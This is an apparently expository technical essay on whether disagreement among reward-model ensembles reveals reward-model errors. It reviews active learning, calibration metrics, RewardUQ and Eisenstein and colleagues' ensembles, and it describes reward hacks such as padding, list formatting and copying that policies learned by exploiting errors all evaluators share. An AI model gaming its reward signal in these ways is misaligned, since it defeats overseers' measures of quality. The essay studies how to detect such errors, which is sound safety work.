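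Disagreement can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most bad responses when the false-alarm rate must be low. If disagreement is normally distributed with the same spread among fine and bad responses, an AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to catching about 23% of the bad ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Catching half of them at that rate takes an AUROC of 0.95.

The remaining measure is the average size of the errors after removing the responses with the most disagreement. Across all eight responses, the average is 0.79. Without G and H, the two with the highest disagreement, it falls to 0.52. Removing two responses at random would leave it at 0.79 on average, and removing the two with the largest errors would lower it to 0.47. Removing responses by disagreement therefore achieves most of the possible reduction, although it leaves in C, which has a large error.

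All of these numbers should be compared with a baseline that needs only one reward model, which is how close that model's predicted preference is to 50%. An ensemble justifies its extra compute only if its disagreement predicts errors better than this baseline does. Pooling different prompts can also make disagreement look more useful than it is. If the members disagree more about code than about recipes, and also make larger errors on code, the pooled correlation will be positive even if disagreement is useless for finding the bad answer among 16 answers to one coding question. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, so a test for that use should compare answers within each prompt.

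### Calibrated predictions can hide uninformative disagreement

An ensemble's average prediction is calibrated if responses given a 70% chance of winning a comparison win 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and its actual win rate, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

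Suppose that the true probability is 90% for half of the comparisons and 50% for the rest, and that the ensemble predicts 70% for all of them. The calibration error is zero, but every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. A useful disagreement measure has to rank errors on individual inputs, but calibration averages those errors out. Calibration also doesn't use the disagreement values. Randomly shuffling them among the inputs would leave the calibration error unchanged but reduce the rank correlation between disagreement and error to about zero.

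*RewardUQ* extends calibration to the upper and lower bounds that an ensemble puts on each preference probability. Its measure penalises a lower bound above the actual frequency or an upper bound below it. It doesn't penalise bounds that are too wide, so an ensemble with very large, random disagreement would still score well.

Something similar happens when language models rate their own reasoning. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods whose confidence matches their average accuracy but often fails to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

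### Choosing which comparisons to label

Much of the early evidence comes from active learning, where an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. If disagreement identifies the comparisons a reward model can learn most from, labelling those should improve the model faster than labelling random ones. This test is indirect because a selection rule can fail even when disagreement is informative.

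In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement among three reward predictors to choose which one in ten of their sampled clip pairs to label. To see whether this helped, they also trained agents with randomly chosen pairs but kept the ensemble, so that only the selection differed. The true reward function supplied 700 labels for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They averaged the results over five runs for each robotics task and three for each Atari game.

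Selecting queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation to choosing queries by the expected value of the information. Gleave and Irving later read the same results more favourably, as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. Some of the variation between tasks may be chance, because each task had only three to five runs and reinforcement learning was unstable.

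Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. The first experiments used CartPole, a simple task in which an agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Even there, the results were so variable that the initial comparison needed 40 runs. The main selection rule was Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which scores a comparison by

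$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from member $i$, $\bar p$ the average over the $k$ members, and $H$ the entropy, which is highest at 50%. The score is 0 when four members all predict 50%, and 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 when two predict 95% and two predict 5%.

Choosing ten comparisons at a time made BALD less efficient than choosing one, presumably because the ten highest-scoring comparisons often resembled each other. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each round helped both BALD and random selection. Even with one comparison per round and retraining from scratch, no selection rule beat random selection in CartPole, and replacing the ensemble with dropout made no significant difference.

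Clarke then tested the uncertainty estimates by adding duplicates to the pools. Each pool contained 50 sampled pairs of clips plus 50 copies of one of those pairs. Random selection wasted about half its labels on the copies and needed many more labels to solve the task, while BALD did about as well as before. The result is encouraging, but it mainly shows that disagreement about a comparison falls once the members have trained on it. A detector needs disagreement to be high on inputs where the members are wrong, which is a harder requirement.

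The remaining explanation is that CartPole was too easy. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, and an ensemble trained on so few labels gives poor uncertainty estimates. Clarke next used a 4-by-4 grid with a goal cell and a lava cell, where about 95% of randomly generated clips earned no reward and about 1% earned a positive one. On this grid, selection by BALD or by the standard deviation of the members' predictions needed fewer labels than random selection, over three random seeds. In a single run on an easier grid without lava, where 17% of clips reached the goal, BALD had no advantage.

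Selecting clips by disagreement seems to help when the reward model needs many labels and informative clips are rare, provided that some of them are among the candidates. This may explain why results differed so much between the 2017 tasks, though findings from a 4-by-4 grid may not apply to Atari.

### The summarisation experiments of 2022

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to use active learning to choose which comparisons people label when fine-tuning a language model. They used human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. They also tested on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles to measure performance on unfamiliar data. In the active learning experiment, they trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on up to 4,096 labels. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random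 and obtained the label for the one that seemed most informative.

The experiment tested three rules for choosing the most informative comparison. Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Thompson sampling picks an ensemble member at random and takes the comparison that member gives the highest reward. The variance rule takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities differ most. Over five random seeds, none of the rules did significantly better than random choice on either Reddit posts or news articles.

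The failure of uncertainty sampling is easy to explain. People differ on many of the comparisons near 50%, so the labels for those comparisons are mostly noise. Selecting by variance is supposed to avoid this problem, so its failure was more surprising. Perhaps disagreement among the reward models predicted error poorly, or perhaps it predicted error well but the selection rule used it badly. All comparisons may also have been about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could have helped.

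To separate these possibilities, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle, a reward model fitted to all the human data, and used its predicted probabilities to draw new labels at random. They then trained ensembles on part of this relabelled data. Since they knew the exact probability behind every label, they could measure the error of each prediction directly, as the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's. For example, if the oracle predicts 80% and the ensemble predicts 60%, the error is about 0.1. Finally, they computed the Spearman correlation between this error and the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities.

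The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result for any ensemble in the study. It also rose modestly as model size increased from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. By the study's calculation, disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variance in error. These correlations are weak. If we pick two comparisons at random and guess that the one with more disagreement has the larger error, a correlation of 0.25 makes the guess right 58% of the time and 0.36 makes it right 62% of the time, assuming the two quantities are jointly normal after a suitable rescaling. The predicted probabilities in the same study, by contrast, were well calibrated.

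Even the 0.36 may be slightly flattering. Suppose that the ensemble's margin is wrong by a small amount $\delta$ on a comparison with probability $p$. The KL divergence is then about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2,$$

which shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. The variance of the probabilities shrinks too, so some positive correlation would appear even if the members' disagreement about margins were unrelated to their errors in margins. The effect was probably small here, because the reward models trained on all the human labels agreed with people only 61 to 65% of the time on the Reddit test set, so most of their calibrated predictions must have been fairly close to 50%. Reward models that make more confident predictions would need a check for it.

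Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with little data because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because their experiments included no separately pretrained members.

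They also gave reasons the result might not generalize. They studied a single task, on which random selection may be unusually hard to beat. The algorithm could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative. They also hadn't tried some other methods of estimating uncertainty.

Their suggestion that thousands of members might be enough, which extrapolates from the rise between 3 and 42 members, seems too optimistic. Adding members from the same procedure only gives a more precise measurement of the spread of that procedure's results. If scores are normally distributed, 42 members already determine the standard deviation to within about 11%, so little measurement error remains. If the members agree on a wrong answer because they share a pretrained model, a thousand more will agree on it too.

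### Four methods on larger models

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, brings the question to newer models. It compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters and dropout with a Bayesian linear head, which estimates uncertainty from a single final layer. If $z$ is the response's hidden state and $z^+_j$ and $z^-_j$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses in training comparison $j$, the Bayesian head's uncertainty is

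$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_j (z^+_j - z^-_j)(z^+_j - z^-_j)^\top + \lambda I.$$

This is large when $z$ points in a direction where the training pairs rarely differed. The constant $\lambda$ keeps it finite in directions where they never differed.

The base models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions of up to 8 billion already tuned as reward models. LoRA ensembles and dropout needed more compute, so the experiments with them used models of up to only 4 billion parameters. Training used three preference data sets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and all the tests used RewardBench.

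The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that are both confident (the two responses' intervals don't overlap) and right, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate. *RewardUQ* combines the two in a ranking score. With $T$ right and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

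$$\frac{C_T}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F + \alpha T},$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the main comparison. Four invented cases with 100 comparisons each show what this rewards.

| Case | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Score, $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative uncertainty | 80 | 50 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty unrelated to errors | 80 | 44 | 11 | 0.22 | 0 |
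| Always confident | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 | 0 |

The more accurate model in the last row has no uncertainty estimate, but it scores higher than the model whose uncertainty is informative. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes this advantage. Even then, the score doesn't isolate disagreement, because a comparison can count as confident due to a large margin as well as a small spread. Using an interval of the same width for every response would still give a positive score, since predictions with large margins are usually right more often.

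The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. But base models already tuned as reward models improved both prediction accuracy and the confident-true rate, so the ranking partly reflects better reward models rather than better uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, though it fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. Because the Bayesian head has no members that could disagree, the comparison gives no reason to think that an ensemble's disagreement is the best measure available.

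Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. The calibration plots, which cover models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, support this explanation less clearly. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but when they were certain, they were slightly overconfident too.

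*RewardUQ* leaves out tests inside a reinforcement learning loop so that the details of policy training don't obscure the quality of the estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but every response in it comes from a fixed benchmark.

### Stronger results outside reward modelling

Disagreement predicted errors much better among language models used to simulate people's answers. In *Wrong Together* (2026), disagreement among simulators predicted which of the ensemble's estimated differences (contrasts) were invalid with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.16 lower for absolute levels. Reward models may show the same pattern for a different reason, since their raw scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

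The study also includes appropriate baselines. Disagreement's AUROC was 0.23 higher than entropy's. For five of the six simulators, the spread among a simulator's repeated samples barely predicted its errors (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58), while its disagreement with the other simulators predicted them better (0.75 to 0.80). An ensemble with only one model from each pretraining family matched the full ensemble's AUROC of 0.88.

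These simulators came from different pretraining families, unlike the members in the summarisation experiments, so the result fits Gleave and Irving's explanation. But the task, the models and the definition of error also differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that the variety of the models caused the difference. *Wrong Together* estimates that 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators.

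Some studies of reward models themselves show only that the models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* compared ten reward models, which were heads on one 2-billion-parameter model. They also differed in the margin between the accepted and rejected responses, so an arbitrary constant added to each model's scores can't explain their disagreement. Testing whether disagreement predicts errors also requires checking whether the margins vary more on the pairs that the heads get wrong.

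### From benchmarks to optimised responses

Unlike the responses in a benchmark, optimised responses were chosen for their high scores under the ensemble being tested. In the example with eight responses, if the true rewards are about equal, best-of-n will pick C, the most overrated response, and not G or H, which the ensemble underrates. Yet the AUROC of 0.80 is mostly due to G and H, the two responses whose large errors disagreement did detect. If only overrating by more than one point counts as bad, C is the only bad response, and its disagreement exceeds that of just two of the other seven, so the AUROC falls to 0.29.

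*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when best-of-n search optimises an ensemble's average score, it can exploit errors shared by all the members, because these errors shift the average but don't show up as disagreement. A benchmark on which most errors are specific to one member would therefore overstate how useful disagreement is against such a search.

Optimisation also changes the behaviour that the reward model has to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of an agent's training. As the agent changed, these predictors captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. Early clips probably contained little play like this, so a test on held-out early clips might well have missed the problem.

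Disagreement may not still rank errors after such a shift, so this needs testing. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a reason for doubt from world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. It compared five models trained with different random seeds. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 on situations like those that the task's own policy produces, but 0.03 under random behaviour, which is too weak to conclude anything. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the familiar data. Combining disagreement with a score for how well the data covered each case ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

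If reward models behave the same way, disagreement would be least reliable on the most novel inputs, where a detector is most needed. The analogy is loose, though, because world models predict future observations rather than preferences, and an optimised policy moves towards high reward rather than acting at random.

A test meant to support a detector for optimised responses should therefore use such responses. The developer can sample responses from versions of the policy saved during training, or draw best-of-$n$ winners for increasing values of $n$, and have people or a stronger reward model score them alongside ordinary responses to the same prompts. The developer should then report rank correlation, AUROC and the remaining error separately for each level of optimisation, counting only overrated responses as errors. Pooled results could look good because optimised responses have both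 more disagreement and larger errors than ordinary ones, even if disagreement were no help in distinguishing good optimised responses from bad ones.

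## Finding errors that all members share

Disagreement reveals only the part of the members' errors that differs between members. If every member overrates padded answers by the same amount, their scores agree and disagreement doesn't flag those answers. The amount of error that disagreement misses depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated, and adding more members doesn't reduce it.

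### How correlation hides error

Write each member's score $r_i$ as the true reward plus an error $e_i$. Suppose that every error has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and that any two members' errors have correlation $c$. The true reward cancels out of the difference between two members' scores, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - r_j)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(e_i - e_j)^2\big] = s^2 + s^2 - 2cs^2 = 2s^2(1-c).$$

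The sample variance of $n$ scores, computed with a divisor of $n-1$, is half the average squared difference between pairs of members' scores, so its expected value is $s^2(1-c)$ for any number of members. (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* divides by $n$ instead, which multiplies this result by $(n-1)/n$.) With $s = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, a typical member is wrong by 1, but the spread among the members' scores is only $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32.

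Averaging the members' scores barely helps at that correlation. The variance of the error in their mean is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c\right),$$

which for positive $c$ never falls below $cs^2$. The table shows the results for five members with $s = 1$.

| Correlation $c$ | Visible spread | Typical error of the mean | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
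| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

A detector could still work if the correlation were 0.9 on every input. The spread would always be about 0.32 times $s$, so it would still be larger where errors are typically larger, and a threshold computed from held-out data would account for the scale. The detector can fail when the correlation is higher on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose $s = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ on familiar responses, but $s = 2$ and $c = 0.9$ on a new kind of response. The typical error doubles, but the spread falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

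The calculation also assumed that errors average to zero. If all members share a bias $b$, it cancels out of every difference between their scores, so the spread stays the same. But the mean squared error of the ensemble's average score rises by $b^2$.

Selecting for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose best-of-16 chooses among equally good responses by the mean score of five members, with normally distributed errors, $s = 1$ and $c = 0.9$. The winner's mean score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Its expected variance across members will be the same as any other candidate's, because the average of such errors is independent of the differences between members. Disagreement can identify an overrated winner only if responses on which members differ more also tend to have larger errors in the mean.

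No statistic computed from the members' scores alone can reveal an error that all members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that adding any function of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. (The proof uses functions that average zero over the candidate responses, so that errors still average zero.) Scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 are therefore compatible with a true reward of either 3 or −7. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a test that runs the code in a response, or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

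### A feature that never occurred in training

Reward models can share errors even when nothing in the training data is wrong. Suppose three linear reward models score a response as $r_i = w_i f + v_i g$, where $f$ is a familiar feature and $g$ is a feature that was zero in every training comparison. Training brings the weights on $f$ to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Without weight decay, each $v_i$ keeps its starting value, like $a - b$ in the earlier toy model. The true weights are 1 on $f$ and −10 on $g$.

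| Case | Members' scores | Mean | Spread | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar response ($f=1$, $g=0$) | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| New response ($f=1$, $g=1$), all $v_i$ start at 0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.08 | −9 |
| Same new response, $v_i$ start at −2, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.1, 1.5, 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.55 | −9 |

(The spreads divide by three. Dividing by two would give 0.10 and 1.90.)

When the members share a starting point, the new feature doesn't affect the spread, however harmful it is. Random starting weights make the spread 19 times as large. The mean score is still 10 points too high, but the larger spread shows that the members have no common evidence about $g$.

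The spread of 1.55 doesn't measure how bad the response is. It would be the same if the true weight on $g$ were 0 and the mean score were exactly right. It also depends on the scale of the starting weights, since weights a hundred times smaller would give a spread of only 0.10. Random starting weights can therefore make disagreement a measure of novelty, but only if they are large enough for the spread they cause to stand out from the ordinary spread.

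A finetune ensemble falls between the two cases. Its members have different random final layers but start with the same encoder. If the encoder's hidden state contains no information about $g$, none of the final layers can respond to $g$. This would fit Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a common pretrained model makes the members too similar.

### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings each

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion in a paper first released in 2023 and published in 2024. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch. The versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on each task. This produced 25 reward models for each size and task, so pairs that share a pretrained model can be compared with pairs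 that don't.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data.

The reward models diverged when one of them was used to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries. The 3-billion-parameter model that made the choice scored the winner 2.21 points above a single random summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. So about 11% of the apparent gain disappears with a change of fine-tuning seed, and 24% with a change of pretraining. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model can reveal only the smaller gap. The other 76% of the gain also appears, on average, in the scores of separately pretrained models, and those scores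 can't show how much of it is real.

Pretraining had a smaller effect on which summary reward models chose at 3 billion parameters than at the two smaller sizes. At 220 million parameters, two reward models chose the same best-of-16 summary 70% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 45% if they didn't. The figures were 65% and 39% at 770 million, and 57% and 40% at 3 billion. Three sizes are too few to predict the effect at hundreds of billions of parameters.

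Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models. A pretrain ensemble had one member from each pretraining run, while a finetune ensemble had five members from the same run. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores to choose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The table shows how often the response that each method chose beat one from the starting policy.

| Task and size of each member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
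|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Finetune ensembles gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over a single model, and pretrain ensembles gained 2.5 to 5.8. On Reddit summaries, a single model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as a pretrain ensemble of five models with 770 million each, but the ensemble did better on dialogue.

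These percentages came from the judgments of a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the members' mistakes. As a check, the researchers prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, to compare responses from the runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its comparisons confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries. On dialogue, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single models.

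Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. The T5 judge's scores fell as the optimised reward rose, most often with single models but also in many cases with finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, the scores fell only when the members had 220 million parameters. But PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's scores did, which suggests that the T5 judge gave high scores to some of the same bad outputs as the members. The advantage of separate pretraining also varied. With 3-billion-parameter members and the weakest KL penalty on Reddit summaries, the T5 judge gave the pretrain ensemble's policy an average reward of 2.37 and the finetune ensemble's policy 2.36, compared with 1.73 for single models.

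These results suggest that separately pretrained members make less similar mistakes. They don't directly show that the spread of such members' scores is a better warning sign, because the main comparisons used the mean score.

### Reward hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then searched by hand for ways the optimised policies had become worse. They found five and tracked each one through reinforcement learning, comparing policies trained on a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models with policies trained on each of its members.

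In dialogue, about 50% of responses had a list format after training on the ensemble, and the same happened with three of its five members. In the preference data, the rate was about 8% for both preferred and rejected responses. The 8% describes the data, not the policy before training, so reinforcement learning may have caused less than the full difference between 8% and 50%.

Reddit summaries became about twice as long under the ensemble and copied more from the original post. The average longest copied passage grew from 28 to 49 characters, according to the 2023 version of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward. Ensembles of either kind helped little on this task, perhaps because the same simple strategy of writing less could earn a high reward from every model.

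All members can reward the same hack and still disagree about how much it is worth. Suppose three members add 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points for each extra hundred words. On a response with 400 unnecessary words, they add 2, 4 and 6 points. Every member rewards the padding, but the spread it causes is 1.63, four times what it would be for 100 words, so an alarm based on spread might well go off. The published plots show the policies' behaviour, not the spread of the members' scores on the hacked outputs. The members' rankings did grow less alike during reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, so there was some disagreement to detect. Still, the paper gives one real example of a long, unresponsive dialogue reply that all the members rated highly. How often an alarm would have missed such replies is unknown.

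Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members share errors because they extrapolate alike. Earlier work had found that an ensemble of classifiers estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimates it far from the training data. During training, a policy can move its outputs into such a region, where all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to fail in the same way, since it also doesn't account for distance from the data.

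This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Some of the effect in classifiers may also come from using probabilities, which hide differences between large margins. Reward scores are unbounded, so a detector that uses the raw margins may do somewhat better than the classifier results suggest.

### What a convergence theorem assumes

A theorem from 2026 seems to offer a way out, which is to add members until the ensemble is right. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study a policy that exactly maximises its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. They compare the policy that is optimal for the true reward $r^*$ with the one that is optimal for a learned reward $R$. The loss in true reward is at most

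$$C_\lambda \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}\;\lVert R - r^* \rVert,$$

where the last factor is the root-mean-square error of $R$ over the starting policy's responses and $C_\lambda$ depends on the penalty.

Let $R$ be the average of $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same distribution. If the mean of that distribution equals $r^*$ for every input and the rewards are bounded, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The loss in true reward shrinks at least that fast, so an ensemble four times as large would halve the bound on that loss.

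The assumption about the mean matters most. In a finetune ensemble, given one pretrained model and one set of comparisons, runs with different seeds are independent draws from a single distribution. But the mean of that distribution is the average reward model that this pretrained model and these comparisons produce, including any mistakes they cause in every run. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to that average, which may be far from the true reward.

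One could instead treat the pretrained model as a random draw too, and hope that mistakes cancel out over many pretrainings. The members of a finetune ensemble are then no longer independent, because they all share one pretrained model. The same shared error is therefore a bias when the pretrained model is held fixed and a correlation between members when it is treated as random.

Among the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, those with the same pretraining agreed more often than the others on both Reddit summaries and dialogue, so pretraining made a difference. A pretrain ensemble, whose members are pretrained separately, removes this dependence, but its members still share their preference data and architecture. They also all rewarded some of the same hacks, which is hard to reconcile with a mean equal to the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume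 unbiased reward models and leave systematic bias to future work.

With $s = 1$ and independent errors, going from 4 members to 100 reduces the typical error of the mean from 0.50 to 0.10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only from 0.79 to 0.71, and adding more members can't bring it below a floor of 0.707. A developer can look for this floor by scoring labelled responses with larger and larger subsets of an ensemble and plotting the error of the mean against subset size. If the curve flattens early, the members share most of the remaining error. The labels must be reliable, because noise in them would also produce a floor.

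The bound also uses an average over the starting policy's responses, where novel responses are rare. If a response type appears once in 10,000 samples and has an error of 10 points, and all other errors are zero, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Optimisation could make that type common. The constant $C_\lambda$ has to cover this possibility, so the guarantee can be very loose when the KL penalty is weak.

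### How correlated the errors are

Most recent measurements come from language models that answer questions or judge responses, and few come from trained reward models. These measurements still give an idea of how much independence comes from combining models from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Better base models may therefore make an ensemble more accurate while making its remaining mistakes harder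 to detect.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

Judging responses is closer to what a reward model does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give the same information is

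$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c},$$

which comes to 2.18 for these nine. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. On response pairs from RewardBench, the nine were worth 2.0.

In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. A detector that treats unanimity as proof of a reliable score would have passed all 29 errors. The difficulty of items on which people also disagree explained little of the shortfall in accuracy.

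Correlations between numerical errors are often higher, but the way they are measured can inflate them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation would occur even with perfect forecasters. If three forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance, they all miss by 40 points when it happens and by 60 points in the other direction when it doesn't. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, who also face random outcomes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole figure.

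The same problem arises when a stronger reward model is used as the standard of truth. Suppose that the members' errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and that the standard has independent errors with variance 0.5. The standard's errors then appear to be errors that every member shares, so the measured correlation rises to $(0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5)$, or 0.67, although the members' disagreement doesn't change. If the standard shares errors with the members, this can instead make the measured correlation too low.

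*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes using two standards whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. The method measures each member's error against both standards and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, so the standards' own mistakes cancel on average. Human judgement and an automatic test might come close to meeting this condition, but two reward models probably wouldn't. The scores of two held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the standards contradict each other, it's hard to tell which errors the members share. The study also estimated that four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation near 0.56 between their errors if the error variances are equal. This estimate has the same weakness because it relied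 on a single learned standard.

One optimisation experiment avoids this difficulty by using problems with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the average judgement of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Using four model families therefore did not prevent overoptimisation. Because the training reward used only the average, the experiment does not show whether disagreement among the four evaluators would have given a warning.

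A finetune ensemble probably has a higher error correlation than these mixed groups, since its members share everything except a few random choices. However, the figures aren't directly interchangeable, because choosing the same wrong option differs from overrating a response by the same amount, and a correlation measured on ordinary questions may not hold on optimised responses.

### Tracing a shared error to its source

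The easiest way to look for shared errors is to watch how the policy's outputs change. During training, a developer can plot the average response length, the share of responses that contain lists, the share that contain numbers, and the length of the longest passage copied from the prompt. The plot should also show the starting policy's values and the range in the preference data. A value that moves far from the starting policy's and well outside that range needs a closer look, even if the members agree.

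Such a plot can't show that the change is bad, since longer answers are sometimes better. To find out, the developer can edit a sample of responses, changing only the suspicious feature, for example by turning paragraphs into lists with the same content. If every member's score rises and people don't prefer the edited versions, the members share an error. This works only for features that someone thought to examine, so the developer also needs to read a sample of the outputs.

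The next step is to find the cause, because a new member that shares the cause will probably share the error. Common causes are the labels, the pretrained model, the architecture and the training objective.

The developer can start with the labels, which are the easiest to inspect, and compare how often the feature occurs in preferred and rejected responses. In Eisenstein and colleagues' Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and reinforcement learning amplified both tendencies. In the dialogue data, lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so a simple preference for lists in the labels doesn't explain that hack. New annotators can then judge pairs that differ only in the feature. If they reject what the original annotators preferred, the labels are at fault. If they agree with the original labels on short responses but not on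 long ones, the members probably extrapolated a real preference too far. Training members on separate halves of the same data is a poor test, because both halves contain the same annotators' habits.

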